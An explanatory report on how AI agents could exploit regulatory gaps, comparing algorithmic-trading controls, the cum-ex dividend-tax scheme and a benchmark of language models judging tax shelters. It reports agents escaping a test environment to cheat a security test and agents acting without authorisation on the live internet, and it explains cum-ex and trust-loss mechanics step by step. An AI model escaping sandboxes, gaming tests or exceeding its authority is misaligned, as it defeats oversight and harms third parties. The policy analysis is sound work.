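# AI agents that exploit gaps between legal systems, and what the regulation of algorithmic trading teaches about controlling them

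## What regulatory arbitrage is, and why speed matters

Regulatory arbitrage means arranging an activity so that a lighter rule applies to it while its economic substance stays much the same. A company does this when it books profits in a subsidiary in a low-tax country but leaves its staff, customers and products where they were. Lawyers, accountants and bankers have traditionally done this work by comparing the rules of several countries and looking for gaps between them. An AI agent (an AI system that uses tools to pursue a goal over many steps without a person approving each one) could do much of the same work. If a company tells an agent to cut costs, the agent may find a cheaper legal arrangement, file the papers for it, and start looking for another on the day a government closes the first.

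Governments have little experience supervising software of that sort, but they have long supervised trading algorithms, which decide when to buy and sell and act far faster than the officials who watch them. Since the stock market crash of 1987, regulators and exchanges have tried automatic trading halts, deliberate delays, compulsory checks on orders and a shared record of who traded what. It is an open question whether similar controls would work on an agent that moves between legal systems instead of stock exchanges, and the answer depends on what the agent exploits.

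### Arbitrage, evasion and relocation

Scholars disagree about what counts as regulatory arbitrage. Murray (2026), in *The Offshore Origins of Regulatory Arbitrage*, traces the term to discussions of offshore finance in the era of deregulation, and objects that some writers now use it for every kind of legal avoidance. Two narrower definitions recur in the legal literature. In 1997 Frank Partnoy, a law professor who studied financial derivatives, applied the term to transactions "designed specifically to reduce costs or capture profit opportunities" that arise from differences between laws. In 2010 Victor Fleischer, a tax scholar, focused instead on how parties restructure a deal to exploit "a gap between the economic substance of a transaction and its regulatory treatment". Pollman (2019), in *Tech, Regulatory Arbitrage, and Limits*, presents both definitions and repeats Fleischer's example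 of a company that incorporates in Bermuda to save tax, even though incorporating in Delaware would be the cheapest way to keep its managers in check and its business would be the same in either place.

In ordinary financial arbitrage, a trader buys something where it is cheap and sells it where it is expensive, and this trading pushes the two prices together until the profit is gone. *The Law of Two Prices* (Partnoy, 2019) argues that regulatory arbitrage does not remove its own profit in this way, and gives the example of a bank that holds a share worth $100. If capital rules add a cost of 1%, the share costs the bank $101. A derivative that pays exactly what the share pays, but carries a capital cost of 0.5%, costs $100.50. However many banks switch to the derivative, the capital rules and the fifty-cent advantage stay the same. Only a political decision can remove the advantage, so the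 profit can last for as long as the government takes to act.

Regulatory arbitrage differs from evasion in that a tax evader breaks a rule and depends on the authorities not finding out, whereas a company engaged in arbitrage can usually disclose what it did. The line between the two is blurred, however, and Pollman borrows the legal scholar Leo Katz's term "avoision" for conduct that might count as lawful avoidance or as unlawful evasion. Partnoy wants scholars to stop describing regulatory arbitrage as "perfectly legal". He proposes asking, among other things, whether the people who chose the transaction reasonably believed that it should receive the favourable treatment. That test would be awkward to apply to an arrangement that an AI agent devised, since perhaps nobody held any belief about it.

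Moving to a friendlier country is not always arbitrage either. A firm that shifts its offices, staff and customers abroad has changed what it does, and it takes on the new country's courts, wages and workforce along with its taxes. Pollman calls this bundling, and says that the harder it is to choose one law without the rest, the less room there is for arbitrage. Facebook managed to choose one law in 2018, shortly before the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation took effect. It changed its terms so that its US headquarters, under looser privacy laws, would handle the data of 1.5 billion users instead of its Irish office. The users stayed where they were and kept using the same product. The United Nations University (UNU) essay *The AI Governance Arbitrage* describes a much older case, in which merchants avoided a king's tax by docking a few miles further along the coast.

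### Three kinds of jurisdictional gap

A jurisdictional gap is a difference between two authorities' rules, definitions or enforcement that lets people or companies escape both authorities or choose between them. Many gaps exist because two authorities classify the same thing differently. For example, Irish law once allowed a company's tax residence to depend on where it was managed, while US law looked to where it was incorporated. A subsidiary that Apple incorporated in Ireland and ran from California could therefore be tax resident in neither country. Apple used this difference for years, putting billions of dollars of profit into such subsidiaries. Pollman reports that Apple moved its strategy to Jersey when Irish officials cracked down.

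In other cases, no authority has claimed the activity. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising reporting by MIT Technology Review, describes an example from AI law. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that a group of its agents had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, to cheat on a security test. The AI transparency laws of California, New York and Illinois require developers to report only incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage, or that involve deception that materially raises catastrophic risk. The break-in met none of these criteria, so OpenAI probably had no legal duty to tell anyone. Nobody had arranged the incident to avoid the reporting requirement, but a company could deliberately arrange its activities to do so.

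Even when every part of an activity has a regulator, there may be no regulator who can see all of it. On 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and largely recovered within about twenty minutes. The collapse closely followed a fall in a futures contract on the S&P 500 index, and futures and shares have different federal regulators. Five days later Mary Schapiro, who chaired the shares regulator, told Congress that her staff had obtained extensive data from exchanges and firms but were still working through records of more than 17 million trades in one hour, and could not yet identify a single cause (Schapiro (2010), in *Testimony Concerning the Severe Market Disruption on May 6, 2010*). No one had set out to exploit the division between regulators that day, but a trader who wanted to hide something could spread it across both markets.

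Each kind of gap needs a different remedy. Two countries that define something differently can agree on one definition. If no regulator is responsible for an activity, a legislature has to assign one. If an activity is scattered across several supervisors, they need to pool their records. All of these remedies take negotiation, often between governments with opposed interests. Lancieri (2025), in *AI regulation*, expects attempts to harmonise AI rules to run into difficulty because the countries involved are also competing to lead the technology.

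### Search time and response lag

The response lag is the time from the first use of a gap to when a rule closing it takes effect, and it varies widely. In the Belfer Center's *The Coming AI Hackers* (2021), the security technologist Bruce Schneier compares tax loopholes to flaws in software, and a rule change that closes a known gap to a software patch. Some patches come quickly. After a 2017 US law capped the deduction for property tax, people tried to pay their 2018 bills in advance, and the tax authority disallowed most of these prepayments before 2017 ended. The wait is much longer when the loophole is in the statute and officials can't close it with a ruling. Schneier wrote in Schneier on Security's *How Dangerous Is Anthropic's Mythos AI?* that software companies patch their products in days, while countries usually need years to amend a tax code, partly because lobbyists press legislators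 not to change it.

Search time runs on the other side. It is how long the party exploiting the rules needs to find the next usable gap after a patch. Apple's move from Ireland to Jersey was one turn of this cycle, and a simple model shows what happens when the turns get faster. Suppose that a company uses one gap at a time. The government closes it after L months, the company finds another after S months, and the process repeats. Each cycle lasts L + S months, and for L of those months a gap is open, so

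share of time with a gap open = L / (L + S)

The numbers below are illustrations and come from no measurement.

| Response lag (L) | Search time (S) | Share of time with a gap open |
|---|---|---|
| 36 months | 24 months | 60% |
| 36 months | 1 month | 97% |
| 18 months | 1 month | 95% |
| 1.5 months | 1 month | 60% |

When human searchers need two years to find a gap, the rules hold for 40% of the time. If the search takes a month, they hold for about ten days a year. Halving the government's response time would be hard, and would add only about nine days a year. To get back to 40%, the government would have to write a new rule and bring it into force within six weeks of the first use of each gap. This is because only the ratio of search time to response time matters, so if searchers become 24 times faster, the government must also become 24 times faster for the rules to hold as often as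 before.

The model assumes that new gaps never run out. If only ten existed, and each stayed open for three years, companies would have thirty years of open gaps in total however fast they searched, and halving the response lag would halve that total. Nobody knows how many usable gaps the world's legal systems contain, and each patch adds text in which new ones may appear. The model also assumes, in the government's favour, that a company waits for a patch before it looks for another gap. An agent could search while the present gap was still open and have a replacement ready, in which case some gap would always be open. The model leaves out how much harm each gap does, and it covers only patches, not rules broad enough to catch arrangements that nobody has yet thought of.

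The search for legal gaps has been slow so far partly because people do it. Pollman asks why companies do not engage in more regulatory arbitrage when laws differ in so many ways they could exploit. *Technology Firms and the Limits on Regulatory Arbitrage* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2019) lists five constraints that Fleischer had offered: legal, transactional, professional, ethical and political. An AI agent would weaken at least two of them. It would lower transaction costs by making drafting and filing cheaper, and it has no licence to practise law that a professional body could take away. Legal limits would remain, as would the risk of public anger, because the company that deploys the agent still has a reputation to protect.

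It is unclear how far search time has already fallen. Two experiments, Shelter Check and SocioHack, test whether language models can find loopholes, and results elsewhere have changed quickly. In *Legal Zero-Days*, Sadler and Sherburn (2025) planted flaws in existing laws and found that no model of the time, working without search or other tools, spotted more than 10% of them. By November 2026, according to Schneier (2026) in *AIs Hacking the Law*, a group of researchers had used language models to find what they call a substantial number of previously unrecorded vulnerabilities in German law.

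### How algorithmic trading works, and who regulates it

Stock markets went through this kind of change before tax offices did. A trader can send an exchange two basic kinds of order. A limit order states the worst price the trader will accept, while a market order takes the best price available. The exchange's computer keeps unmatched limit orders in an order book, with the highest offers to buy at the top of one side and the lowest offers to sell at the top of the other. Suppose the cheapest sellers are offering 200 shares at $10.02 each and another 500 at $10.05. A market order to buy 300 shares takes 200 at $10.02 and 100 at $10.05, and the best selling price is now $10.05. Prices move through many such steps.

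A trading algorithm is a program that continuously reads changes in the order book, applies its rules to them, and sends or cancels orders. It usually does this on several venues at once, which are exchanges or other places where orders meet. In 1975 the US Congress called for a system of competing venues linked by technology, so the same share trades in many places. When the price changes on one venue, orders waiting on the others are out of date for an instant. Latency arbitrage is the practice of profiting from those orders by reaching them before their owners can withdraw them.

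Automated trading is too fast for a person to approve each order. In 2010 Schapiro described orders that could "ricochet" from one market to another and set off further trades within milliseconds, and the fastest firms now measure time in microseconds, or millionths of a second. A signal in an optical fibre travels about 200 metres in a microsecond, so trading firms pay to keep their computers in the same building as the exchange's. A person takes around 200,000 microseconds to react to a light coming on. An unsupervised program may therefore do things that a person would have stopped. During the crash of May 2010 some shares sold for a penny because, as Schapiro put it, automated systems "will follow their coded logic regardless of outcome".

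In the United States, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) oversees trading in shares and share options, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) oversees futures. They also oversee self-regulatory organisations, which are industry bodies and exchanges that write and enforce rules for their own members. The largest such industry body is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which supervises brokers. The European Union has had common rules for algorithmic trading since January 2018, under the directive MiFID II. National authorities such as BaFin in Germany and the AMF in France enforce these rules, while the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) drafts the detailed standards and coordinates the authorities' work. Britain has its own regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority.

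So trading has jurisdictional gaps too, both between shares and futures and between countries. But its regulators have an advantage that tax and licensing authorities lack, because even the fastest algorithm can trade a listed share only by sending an order to a venue or a dealer, and in these markets regulators can impose conditions on both. An agent that forms companies does not have to go through any comparable single point of control.

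### A hypothetical payments agent

Trying a control from algorithmic trading on a hypothetical agent helps show whether it would carry over. In this example, a company collects payments for online shops and holds the money for a few days before passing it on. It has told an AI agent to lower its regulatory cost and given it a budget and the authority to form companies, move contracts between them and file documents in three countries, A, B and C. Nobody has told the agent to break the law, and it does not lie in its filings.

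Most of the shops are in country A, where a firm that holds other people's money needs a licence and must set capital aside. Country B classifies money held for less than a week as a transfer in progress and requires neither. The agent forms a subsidiary in B, moves the shops' contracts to it and files the notices that both countries require. The service does not change. If A later extends its licence requirement to foreign firms that serve its residents, the agent searches again, and perhaps divides the service between subsidiaries in B and C so that neither does enough on its own to need a licence anywhere. No single supervisor would then see the whole arrangement.

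Parts of this scenario already exist. *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (Quinn, 2026) describes an agent named Luna that runs a small shop in San Francisco, setting prices, managing stock and hiring employees. A draft Delaware law would let AI agents manage a new type of company under state supervision, though no one had introduced it in the state's General Assembly as of mid-November 2026. Such a company could sign contracts, own property and be sued (Stan, 2026, *Delaware AIC*). Most businesses are more cautious, and a real payments company that gave an agent as much freedom as in this scenario would be unusual in 2026. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) cites a survey by the consultancy Capgemini in which only 2% of 1,500 large organisations had fully scaled up their use of AI agents, and notes that banks have begun to block outside agents from customer accounts.

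No publicly documented case shows a deployed AI agent carrying out regulatory arbitrage across borders on its own initiative. The fullest description is a hypothetical scenario from a study by Erik Hoel and Anthony Aguirre, which Markovic (2026) reports in *AI-run companies could copy themselves to dodge the law*. In the scenario, thousands of AI-run companies are registered in the Marshall Islands and do business in the United States or the EU. When regulators pursue one company, the group goes to court, moves the assets to sister companies and founds new ones to hold them. According to Digital Today, Schneier has suggested that large investment banks are probably already using AI to search tax codes. He offered no evidence, and in his account people give the instructions and choose among the results.

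The closest real incidents come from computer security. *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (Schneier, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute ran one hacking exercise 122 times, and that in 10 of the runs an agent took unauthorised action on the live internet against real people and organisations. Those agents were willing to use means their operators had not approved, but they were not looking for gaps between legal systems. The lack of known cases in tax or licensing is weak reassurance, because a lawful scheme sets off no alarm and the company that profits from it has good reason to keep quiet.

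Four questions can be put to any control that someone might propose for the payments agent.

1. What would trigger it? A control needs an event that somebody can detect. A correctly completed form to register a company looks the same whether or not it is part of a scheme.
2. What exactly would it stop? It might block a single filing, freeze a company or shut down the agent. Shutting down the agent would leave its subsidiaries and contracts in place.
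3. Who has authority over every place the agent can go? A regulator in A can bind the parent company and perhaps the contracts with A's shops. It cannot strike a company off the register in B.
4. How does its speed compare with the agent's? A control that takes effect before a filing does can work at any search time. One that depends on somebody noticing the scheme and writing a new rule adds its own delay to the response lag.

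## Cum-ex: a tax gap that moved abroad when it was half closed

Cum-ex trading was a way to get two refunds for one tax payment. Banks and investors traded shares around the day a company paid its dividend, arranging the deals so that two parties each held a certificate for tax paid only once. The name is Latin for "with" and "without", because the seller sold the shares with the right to the dividend and delivered them without it. Because people planned and ran the whole scheme, it gives a baseline for how long a gap can stay open when nobody is using AI to search for it. The German records are also detailed enough to follow what traders did after a first, incomplete fix.

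### One tax payment, two certificates

Until 2012, a German company withheld part of each dividend as tax and sent it to the tax office. A shareholder who owed less could claim the difference back, but needed a certificate from the custodian bank that held the shares. The bank issued the certificate because companies usually don't know who all their shareholders are. *Steuerausfälle durch ungerechtfertigte Erstattungen von Kapitalertragsteuer* (Bundesregierung, 2013), the German federal government's answer to parliament, explains how traders used this split between paying the tax and certifying it.

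The traders also relied on the way share sales settle. On a German exchange, the seller had two days to deliver. If the dividend fell within those two days, somebody else received the dividend that the buyer had paid for. Clearstream, the central depository for German shares, corrected this by taking the dividend, minus tax, from the seller's bank and passing it to the buyer's bank, which wrote the buyer a tax certificate. This worked when the seller owned the shares, since the real dividend moved on to the buyer. It went wrong in a short sale, where the seller did not yet have the shares. Clearstream could not tell the two kinds of sale apart, because it knew only which banks held shares and not for whom.

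The government's example follows one share worth €100 with a dividend of €4, on which the tax is €1.

1. On 26 March, the last day on which the share carries the dividend, a short seller sells it for €100 through a foreign bank.
2. On 27 March the company pays €1 to the tax office and €3 to the share's real owner, whose bank certifies the €1. The share price drops to €96. The short seller now buys the share from the owner for €96 in a private deal with same-day delivery.
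3. On 28 March the short seller delivers the share to the buyer and pays €3 in place of the missing dividend. The buyer's bank, which knows nothing about the seller, certifies another €1.

| Party | Gives | Gets | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original owner | Share worth €100 | €96, €3 dividend, certificate for €1 | €0 |
| Short seller | €96 and €3 | €100 | +€1 |
| Buyer | €100 | Share worth €96, €3, certificate for €1 | €0 |
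| Tax office | Two refunds of €1 | €1 from the company | −€1 |

The table assumes that both certificate holders can claim in full. The short seller gets the tax office's euro, while the buyer, who has to file the improper claim, only breaks even. The buyer therefore has no reason to take part unless the short seller shares the profit. In the cases decided in BGH (2021), the leading judgment of Germany's Federal Court of Justice (Bundesgerichtshof, BGH), the parties shared it through futures contracts at prices fixed in advance. The profit on each share was often only cents, so they traded millions of shares at a time with borrowed money. One fund in the case started with €34 million, borrowed until it had €680 million, claimed €11.8 million in refunds and stopped trading within weeks.

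### The 2007 law and the move abroad

Bankers and officials had long known about the weakness. *Cum-Ex Trading* (Wagner and Wei, 2020) dates the first warnings to 1992. In May 1997, according to documents that Reuters saw and Customs Today reprinted, Deutsche Bank's tax department suggested an extra levy to make up the lost tax, with an exception for foreign banks and clients. The Association of German Banks sent the finance ministry a similar plan on 20 December 2002, in a letter the government later published in full (Bundesregierung, *Reaktion des Bundesministeriums der Finanzen und der Bundesanstalt für Finanzdienstleistungsaufsicht*, 2014). Under the plan, a German bank acting for a short seller would collect the tax from its client. The association added that the plan could not reach short sales through foreign banks, because Germany could not make those banks collect German tax.

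Parliament adopted the plan with effect from 2007. In the example above, a German bank now had to charge the short seller €4 instead of €3 and send €1 to the tax office, which removed the profit. A foreign bank still charged €3. In 2014 the ministry said it had known only of an abstract possibility, had seen no sign of organised trading, and had received no other proposal. This may explain why nobody hurried, but the association had told the ministry in writing which route would stay open.

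*Schätzung des durch Cum/Ex-Geschäfte mit Leerverkäufen entstandenen Steuerschadens* (Spengel, Dutt and Vay, 2017), written for a parliamentary inquiry, uses Clearstream's records to estimate the lost tax. The records show how much Clearstream collected each year from banks whose clients had sold shares but not yet delivered them.

| Year | From foreign banks (€ million) | From German banks (€ million) | Foreign share |
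|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 100 | 114 | 47% |
| 2006 | 582 | 1,377 | 30% |
| 2007 | 3,166 | 1,332 | 70% |
| 2008 | 4,298 | 1,393 | 76% |
| 2009 | 1,523 | 586 | 72% |
| 2010 | 2,609 | 1,152 | 69% |
| 2011 | 3,891 | 1,089 | 78% |

In the first year of the new law, the amount from foreign banks rose more than fivefold. These banks held few German shares and never received more than 9% of the dividends that Clearstream paid out. Spengel and colleagues think the law may have pushed short sellers to foreign banks, and the timing fits. But the amount from German banks barely changed in 2007, so the figures do not show that existing trading moved abroad. The total more than doubled, and had been growing fast before the law. Some of the German amount came from ordinary sales by owners, which the records don't separate out. Some came from banks that ignored the law. Spengel and colleagues cite three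 court cases in which German custodians had apparently failed to collect the tax, at a cost of about €250 million.

The BGH judgment describes a German private bank that acted as a short seller in 2006. From 2007 it would have had to withhold tax in that role, so it became a buyer instead. By early May 2007, four months after the law took effect and less than a year after the ministry circulated a draft in July 2006, it was buying large blocks of shares from short sellers.

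### How long the full repair took

German tax officials uncovered the organised schemes in 2009, through ordinary assessments and audits. That May the finance ministry began requiring an accountant or tax adviser to state that a claim did not rest on short sales arranged between the parties. The traders reacted before the rule was final. One fund closed in March, after a draft had circulated, but another fund advised by the same group was claiming refunds by the middle of May. In several of the cases before the BGH, an accounting or tax advisory firm supplied the statement even though the parties had arranged such short sales. The amounts in Clearstream's records fell in 2009 and then rose for two years.

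The lasting fix took effect on 1 January 2012. It moved the duty to withhold tax from the company to the bank that pays the shareholder the dividend, so the bank that issues a certificate now also collects the tax. In the example, the short seller's side must hand over the full €4, and the buyer's bank withholds €1 for the tax office. The two certificates are now matched by two tax payments. The rule works without cooperation from a foreign bank because it applies at the buyer's end of the chain. According to the government, the change took until 2012 because banks and Clearstream had to rebuild their settlement systems.

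Spengel and colleagues cite a tax court judgment that places cum-ex short sales as early as 1990, which makes the response lag at least 21 years. Few officials understood the problem for most of that time, so it is also useful to measure the lag from later dates. The full repair came nine years after the banks' letter, five years after the partial law, and less than three years after officials had discovered the organised trading. On Spengel and colleagues' figures, trades through foreign banks cost Germany about €4.9 billion between 2007 and 2011, or roughly €80 million for each month of delay. Of that total, €2.3 billion was lost in 2010 and 2011, when the ministry already knew about the organised trading.

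The 2012 law seems to have worked. Wagner and Wei found that the surge in trading just before German dividend dates disappeared after it. But members of the liberal FDP party maintained in a parliamentary paper (Bundestag, 2021) that altered forms of cum-ex were still on the market, and that the way banks booked certain corrections could still lead to refunds of tax nobody had paid.

### What it cost

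Spengel and colleagues produced the most widely used German estimate of the losses, €7.2 billion for 2005 to 2011. They took the amounts that Clearstream had collected from sellers' banks, worked back to the dividend before tax, and applied each year's tax rate. They call this an absolute minimum because the data start in 2005 and miss trades between two clients of the same bank. That is probably too strong, because the data also include honest sales by owners. The press had reported losses of almost €3.7 billion from 19 known cases. About €1.7 billion of the €7.2 billion comes from German banks after 2006, when the law in principle already required them to collect the tax.

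Wagner and Wei instead compared trading in the three days before each dividend date with a normal level, taken from 100 earlier trading days, and multiplied the excess by the dividend and the tax rate. They estimated a loss of about €10 billion across 4,729 companies in Europe between 2002 and 2018. Germany's share was €1.6 billion, less than a quarter of the Clearstream estimate. One likely reason is that traders arranged most cum-ex deals privately rather than on an exchange, where the extra volume would be easiest to see. The method can also overstate the loss, because investors have lawful reasons to trade around a dividend.

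A figure of €55 billion for Europe comes from a group of news organisations that investigated the trades in 2018. It also counts cum-cum trading, a related scheme. In cum-cum, a foreign investor who cannot reclaim dividend tax lends or sells shares to a domestic bank that can. The bank collects the dividend, claims the tax back, returns the shares and splits the gain. The tax is paid once and refunded once, but the refund goes to a party that held the shares only to claim it. Cum-cum is closer to regulatory arbitrage than cum-ex, because the parties choose between two real tax treatments rather than inventing a tax payment.

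Cum-cum also lasted longer. In the Bundesregierung's *Konsequenzen aus den Cum/Ex- und Cum/Cum-Geschäften* (2017), which records a parliamentary exchange, Green members of parliament credited a 2016 reform with stopping it. In 2025 the Bundesregierung listed 253 suspected cum-cum cases that were still open, including 19 for 2011, 31 for 2012 and 46 for 2015. Some traders may have switched to cum-cum when cum-ex closed, but the rise in open cases is weak evidence for this, since authorities are more likely to have finished with the older ones.

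### The defence of the lawful gap

Defendants and some tax scholars argued that cum-ex was a flaw in the law and that using it was no crime. German tax law can treat someone as the "economic owner" of an asset before legal title passes. In 1999 the Federal Fiscal Court, Germany's highest tax court, held that a person who buys shares on an exchange may become their economic owner as soon as the contract is made. The banks' association applied this to short sales in its 2002 letter. If the buyer already owned the share and the original owner still did, both had received a taxed dividend and could claim the tax back. Supporters of this reading added that parliament knew about the double certificates in 2006 and chose to act only against domestic trades.

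The BGH rejected the argument in 2021. Taxpayers can reclaim only tax withheld from their own income, and nobody had withheld any from the short seller's €3. A refund also requires a certificate, but the certificate cannot replace the tax payment. One share also cannot belong exclusively to two people at once. The 1999 decision concerned a seller who owned the shares, whereas a short seller owns none to pass on. The court therefore treated the refund claims as false statements to the tax authorities, and so as tax evasion. In BGH (2024), it applied the same reasoning to trades from 2006, before the first reform, so the trades had been unlawful even when no rule dealt with them specifically.

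Economists reached a similar view from market data. VoxEU's *Dividend tax withholding and tax fraud* explains that the buyer and short seller in a cum-ex trade had to collude for both to profit, whereas traders in ordinary arbitrage can act separately without knowing each other. The share price falls by about the full dividend, so without collusion the short seller gets the whole gain and the buyer gets nothing. The increase in trading was also much larger in private deals than on the exchange.

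Some evidence supported the defence. The government conceded in 2013 that parts of the official explanation of the 2007 law might be misleading, and the ministry had drafted that law from a letter that assumed double ownership. But the people in the BGH case had agreed in advance how to divide a profit that could only come from the tax office, which makes it hard to believe that they were relying on a legal interpretation. The gap between Germany and other countries was in enforcement. Germany could not make a foreign bank collect the tax, so a claim that was never valid could look valid.

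### Sentences and repayments

The 2021 judgment upheld suspended prison sentences for two traders who had taken part in the scheme to different degrees, and the confiscation of €14 million from one of them and €176.6 million from the private bank's parent company. Tageblatt's *Cum-Ex-Kronzeuge kommt nicht ins Gefängnis* (2026) reports that Hanno Berger, a tax lawyer at the centre of the affair, is in prison, while his former protégé Kai-Uwe Steck, who became the main witness, has avoided it. Courts are still issuing new judgments almost fifteen years after the scheme ended. In November 2026 the BGH announced that it had upheld a sentence of three years and nine months for a former manager in the Luxembourg fund group Sheridan. He and his accomplices had claimed more than €460 million and received a fraction of it, according to *Fondchef får fängelse* (Colliander, 2026). The investigations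 have drawn in as many as 100 current and former employees of the Australian bank Macquarie, according to *Ex-Macquarie banker may dodge prison in tax scandal case* (Matussek, 2026). By August 2026 the German authorities' repayment demands in cum-ex cases had reached €3.57 billion (*Cum-Ex-Rückforderungen steigen auf 3,57 Milliarden Euro*, 2026), about half of the Clearstream estimate.

Denmark says it lost about 12.7 billion kroner (€1.7 billion) to improper dividend tax refunds between 2012 and 2015. In 2024 a Danish court sentenced Sanjay Shah, a British trader who ran the hedge fund Solo Capital, to 12 years in prison, the heaviest fraud sentence in the country's history, and he appealed. Denmark also sued in England to recover the money, but in October 2025 the High Court in London, ruling at first instance, dismissed its claim of about £1.4 billion against Shah and many others. The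 judge found that the Danish tax authority had not proved it was deceived in the ways it alleged, and strongly criticised its checks on refund claims. The two results can both stand because criminal and civil courts in different countries decide different questions. The London judgment suggests that weak checks at home may still count against a government when it tries to recover money abroad years later.

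### What the tax authorities could not see

No official body could see the whole chain of trades. The buyer's tax office saw a certificate that looked correct, and Clearstream saw amounts owed between banks. Only the short seller and those who dealt with it abroad could know that it had sold shares it did not have, and they did not have to report this to the German tax office. Even within Germany, some claims went to local tax offices and others to a federal one. Comparing the total tax shown on all the certificates for one company's dividend with the tax that the company had paid would have exposed the surplus, but identifying the false certificates required trading records from other countries. The organisers made these records harder to get by placing extra brokers, many of them abroad, between buyer and seller, and the government blamed this for much of the delay.

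Tax authorities also failed to share what they knew about the method. Wagner and Wei found no coordinated effort across the EU to deal with cum-ex, although countries including Austria, France, Italy and Spain had reported similar weaknesses. Denmark's losses began in the year Germany's repair took effect. The timing does not prove that the same traders moved there. Still, a systematic warning from Germany in 2009 could have given Denmark up to three years to check its refund procedure.

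### What an agent would change

An AI agent would have gained little from trading faster. Most German companies pay a dividend once a year, and settlement takes days, so a cum-ex trader had months to prepare for each date. Searching faster for a new gap would also have helped little. The private bank took about four months to change roles after the 2007 law, and Germany took another 56 months to close the remaining route. With a search of four months and a response of sixty, the formula gives a gap that is open 94% of the time. Cutting the search to one month would raise this only to 98%.

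The larger difference would be in cost. The trading group in the BGH case took in about €72 million from the deals and had costs of €20 million. It kept a detailed spreadsheet of counterparties, volumes and profit shares for each company's stock, and worked with lawyers, brokers, fund managers and wealthy investors. With expenses like these, a team looks for gaps worth tens of millions. Much of the money went on running the scheme rather than finding the gap, and an agent would still need licensed banks to hold the shares and lenders willing to supply twenty times the investors' capital. But reading, comparing and drafting would become cheap, so gaps too small to interest a team of specialists could be worth using.

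The hypothetical payments agent doesn't need a bank to write false certificates or a partner to share the profit with, because it can form the companies on both sides of a contract itself. If country A passes a rule that binds only domestic firms, the agent can read the rule the day it is published, identify which subsidiaries in B and C fall outside it, and calculate the cost of moving each of the company's contracts, including those with the smallest shops.

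## Shelter Check: testing whether language models can devise tax schemes

The cum-ex traders depended on people who knew share settlement and tax law well enough to spot a flaw in how the two interacted. Shelter Check, a research project, tests whether language models can do similar work from the text of the law alone. It began as a plan to protect governments, but its results also help show how much AI could shorten the search for such flaws. The models in its main experiments date from 2024 and 2025, so later evidence matters too.

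### A plan to find the schemes first

*Shelter Check* (Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2022) proposes software that would read all of US tax law and look for provisions that save tax when combined. Nobody can know how all the parts of that law interact, because the tax code has about 1.7 million words, the regulations under it have another 11.4 million, and courts have decided more than 51,000 federal tax cases.

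One of the paper's examples is a scheme that the accounting firm PwC based on a 1974 ruling by the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority. The IRS ruled that a company that pays for another company's shares with its own stock has a tax cost of zero in the shares it receives. The ruling seemed harmless, because a low tax cost normally increases the owner's taxable gain on a later sale. But when a foreign subsidiary invested cash in US property, its American parent owed tax on an amount equal to the property's tax cost. In PwC's scheme, the subsidiary put its cash and some of its own shares into a new US company in return for that company's shares. The tax cost of those shares was supposedly zero, so the cash reached the United States and the parent owed nothing on it. The IRS revoked the ruling in 2006. Software that compared the draft ruling with existing law in 1974 could have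 flagged the combination before anyone used it.

The tool would also look for lawful planning, because it reduces tax revenue. In one case, business owners had their tax-free retirement accounts own special export companies, and deducted the commissions they paid to those companies, which owed no tax on them. The IRS challenged the arrangement and lost because Congress had expressly enacted both tax breaks.

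Checking a draft law or ruling for tax schemes is much easier than searching the law already in force. If there are 100,000 legal texts and a scheme needs two of them, comparing one new text with the rest takes 100,000 comparisons, while comparing every existing pair takes about five billion. Advisers looking for schemes to sell have to do the larger search, but big accounting and law firms can afford more computing than academics or the IRS.

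Blair-Stanek and colleagues warned that a private firm might build an AI tool for finding tax schemes first and use it quietly for its best-paying clients. The IRS would notice only after enough taxpayers had filed returns that relied on a scheme, possibly years later. They asked for a rule requiring taxpayers to report any scheme that they or their advisers find with AI tools unavailable to the public.

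### Thirty-six schemes and their sabotaged versions

To measure how close language models had come to devising tax schemes, Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme built a dataset of 36 known US schemes for *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?* (2025). They took 29 from the IRS's public list of abusive transactions, four from court decisions, two from well-known drafting flaws in the 2017 tax law and one from an IRS news release. Nine of the schemes are international. The public sources omit the details needed to carry out a scheme, so the researchers spent at least nine hours of expert time working out these details for each one.

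Each file contains the relevant legal texts, the taxpayer's situation, the goals, the steps of the scheme and an analysis of why the steps arguably work. It also has a sabotaged version, in which one changed step makes the scheme fail. In the first scheme, a foreigner whom the United States does not tax owns an asset that cost $100 and is now worth $20. The foreigner puts it into a trust, an American buys into the trust for $20, and the asset moves to a second trust that tax law treats as the American's own. When the second trust sells the asset for $20, the American claims the $80 loss. In the sabotaged version, the foreigner controls the second trust, so the American can't claim the loss.

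In most of the schemes, 21 in all, taxpayers use the wording of the rules to escape a tax altogether. Ten schemes postpone tax, and five shift income or losses between taxpayers. The legal texts are US law and US tax treaties, so even the international schemes do not require a model to compare the domestic laws of two countries, which the payments agent would have to do.

### Judging a scheme

In the first tests, the researchers asked models to judge tax schemes. They used three reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, and an older type of model as a baseline. They asked whether each scheme was "viable", meaning that it had enough legal support to spare a taxpayer who disclosed it from penalties. In a second version of the question, they asked whether it was "correct", meaning that it would also survive in court. Many schemes are viable but incorrect,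 and the taxpayers who use them hope not to be audited.

| Model | Steps of analysis called viable (of 193) | Real schemes called viable (of 36) | Sabotaged schemes called viable (of 36) |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 (OpenAI) | 193 | 35 | 12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 185 | 34 | 14 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (Anthropic) | 193 | 35 | 20 |
| Llama 3.3 70B (Meta, baseline) | 192 | 36 | 31 |

For the two columns on whole schemes, the models were not given the expert's analysis. The high scores in the first column are weak evidence of skill, because the researchers had already revised their analysis to address the models' valid objections. Under the stricter standard, the reasoning models accepted 157 to 170 of the 193 steps. They rated 22 to 31 of the real schemes correct without the analysis and 27 to 33 with it. A good score is hard to define here because the IRS disputes most of these schemes.

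The sabotaged schemes do have a right answer, because no expert would call any of them viable. The reasoning models accepted between a third and more than half of them, often by assuming facts that would make the scheme work. The researchers had rewritten the changed steps until none of the three reasoning models called a sabotaged scheme correct, but the baseline model still called 11 of them correct.

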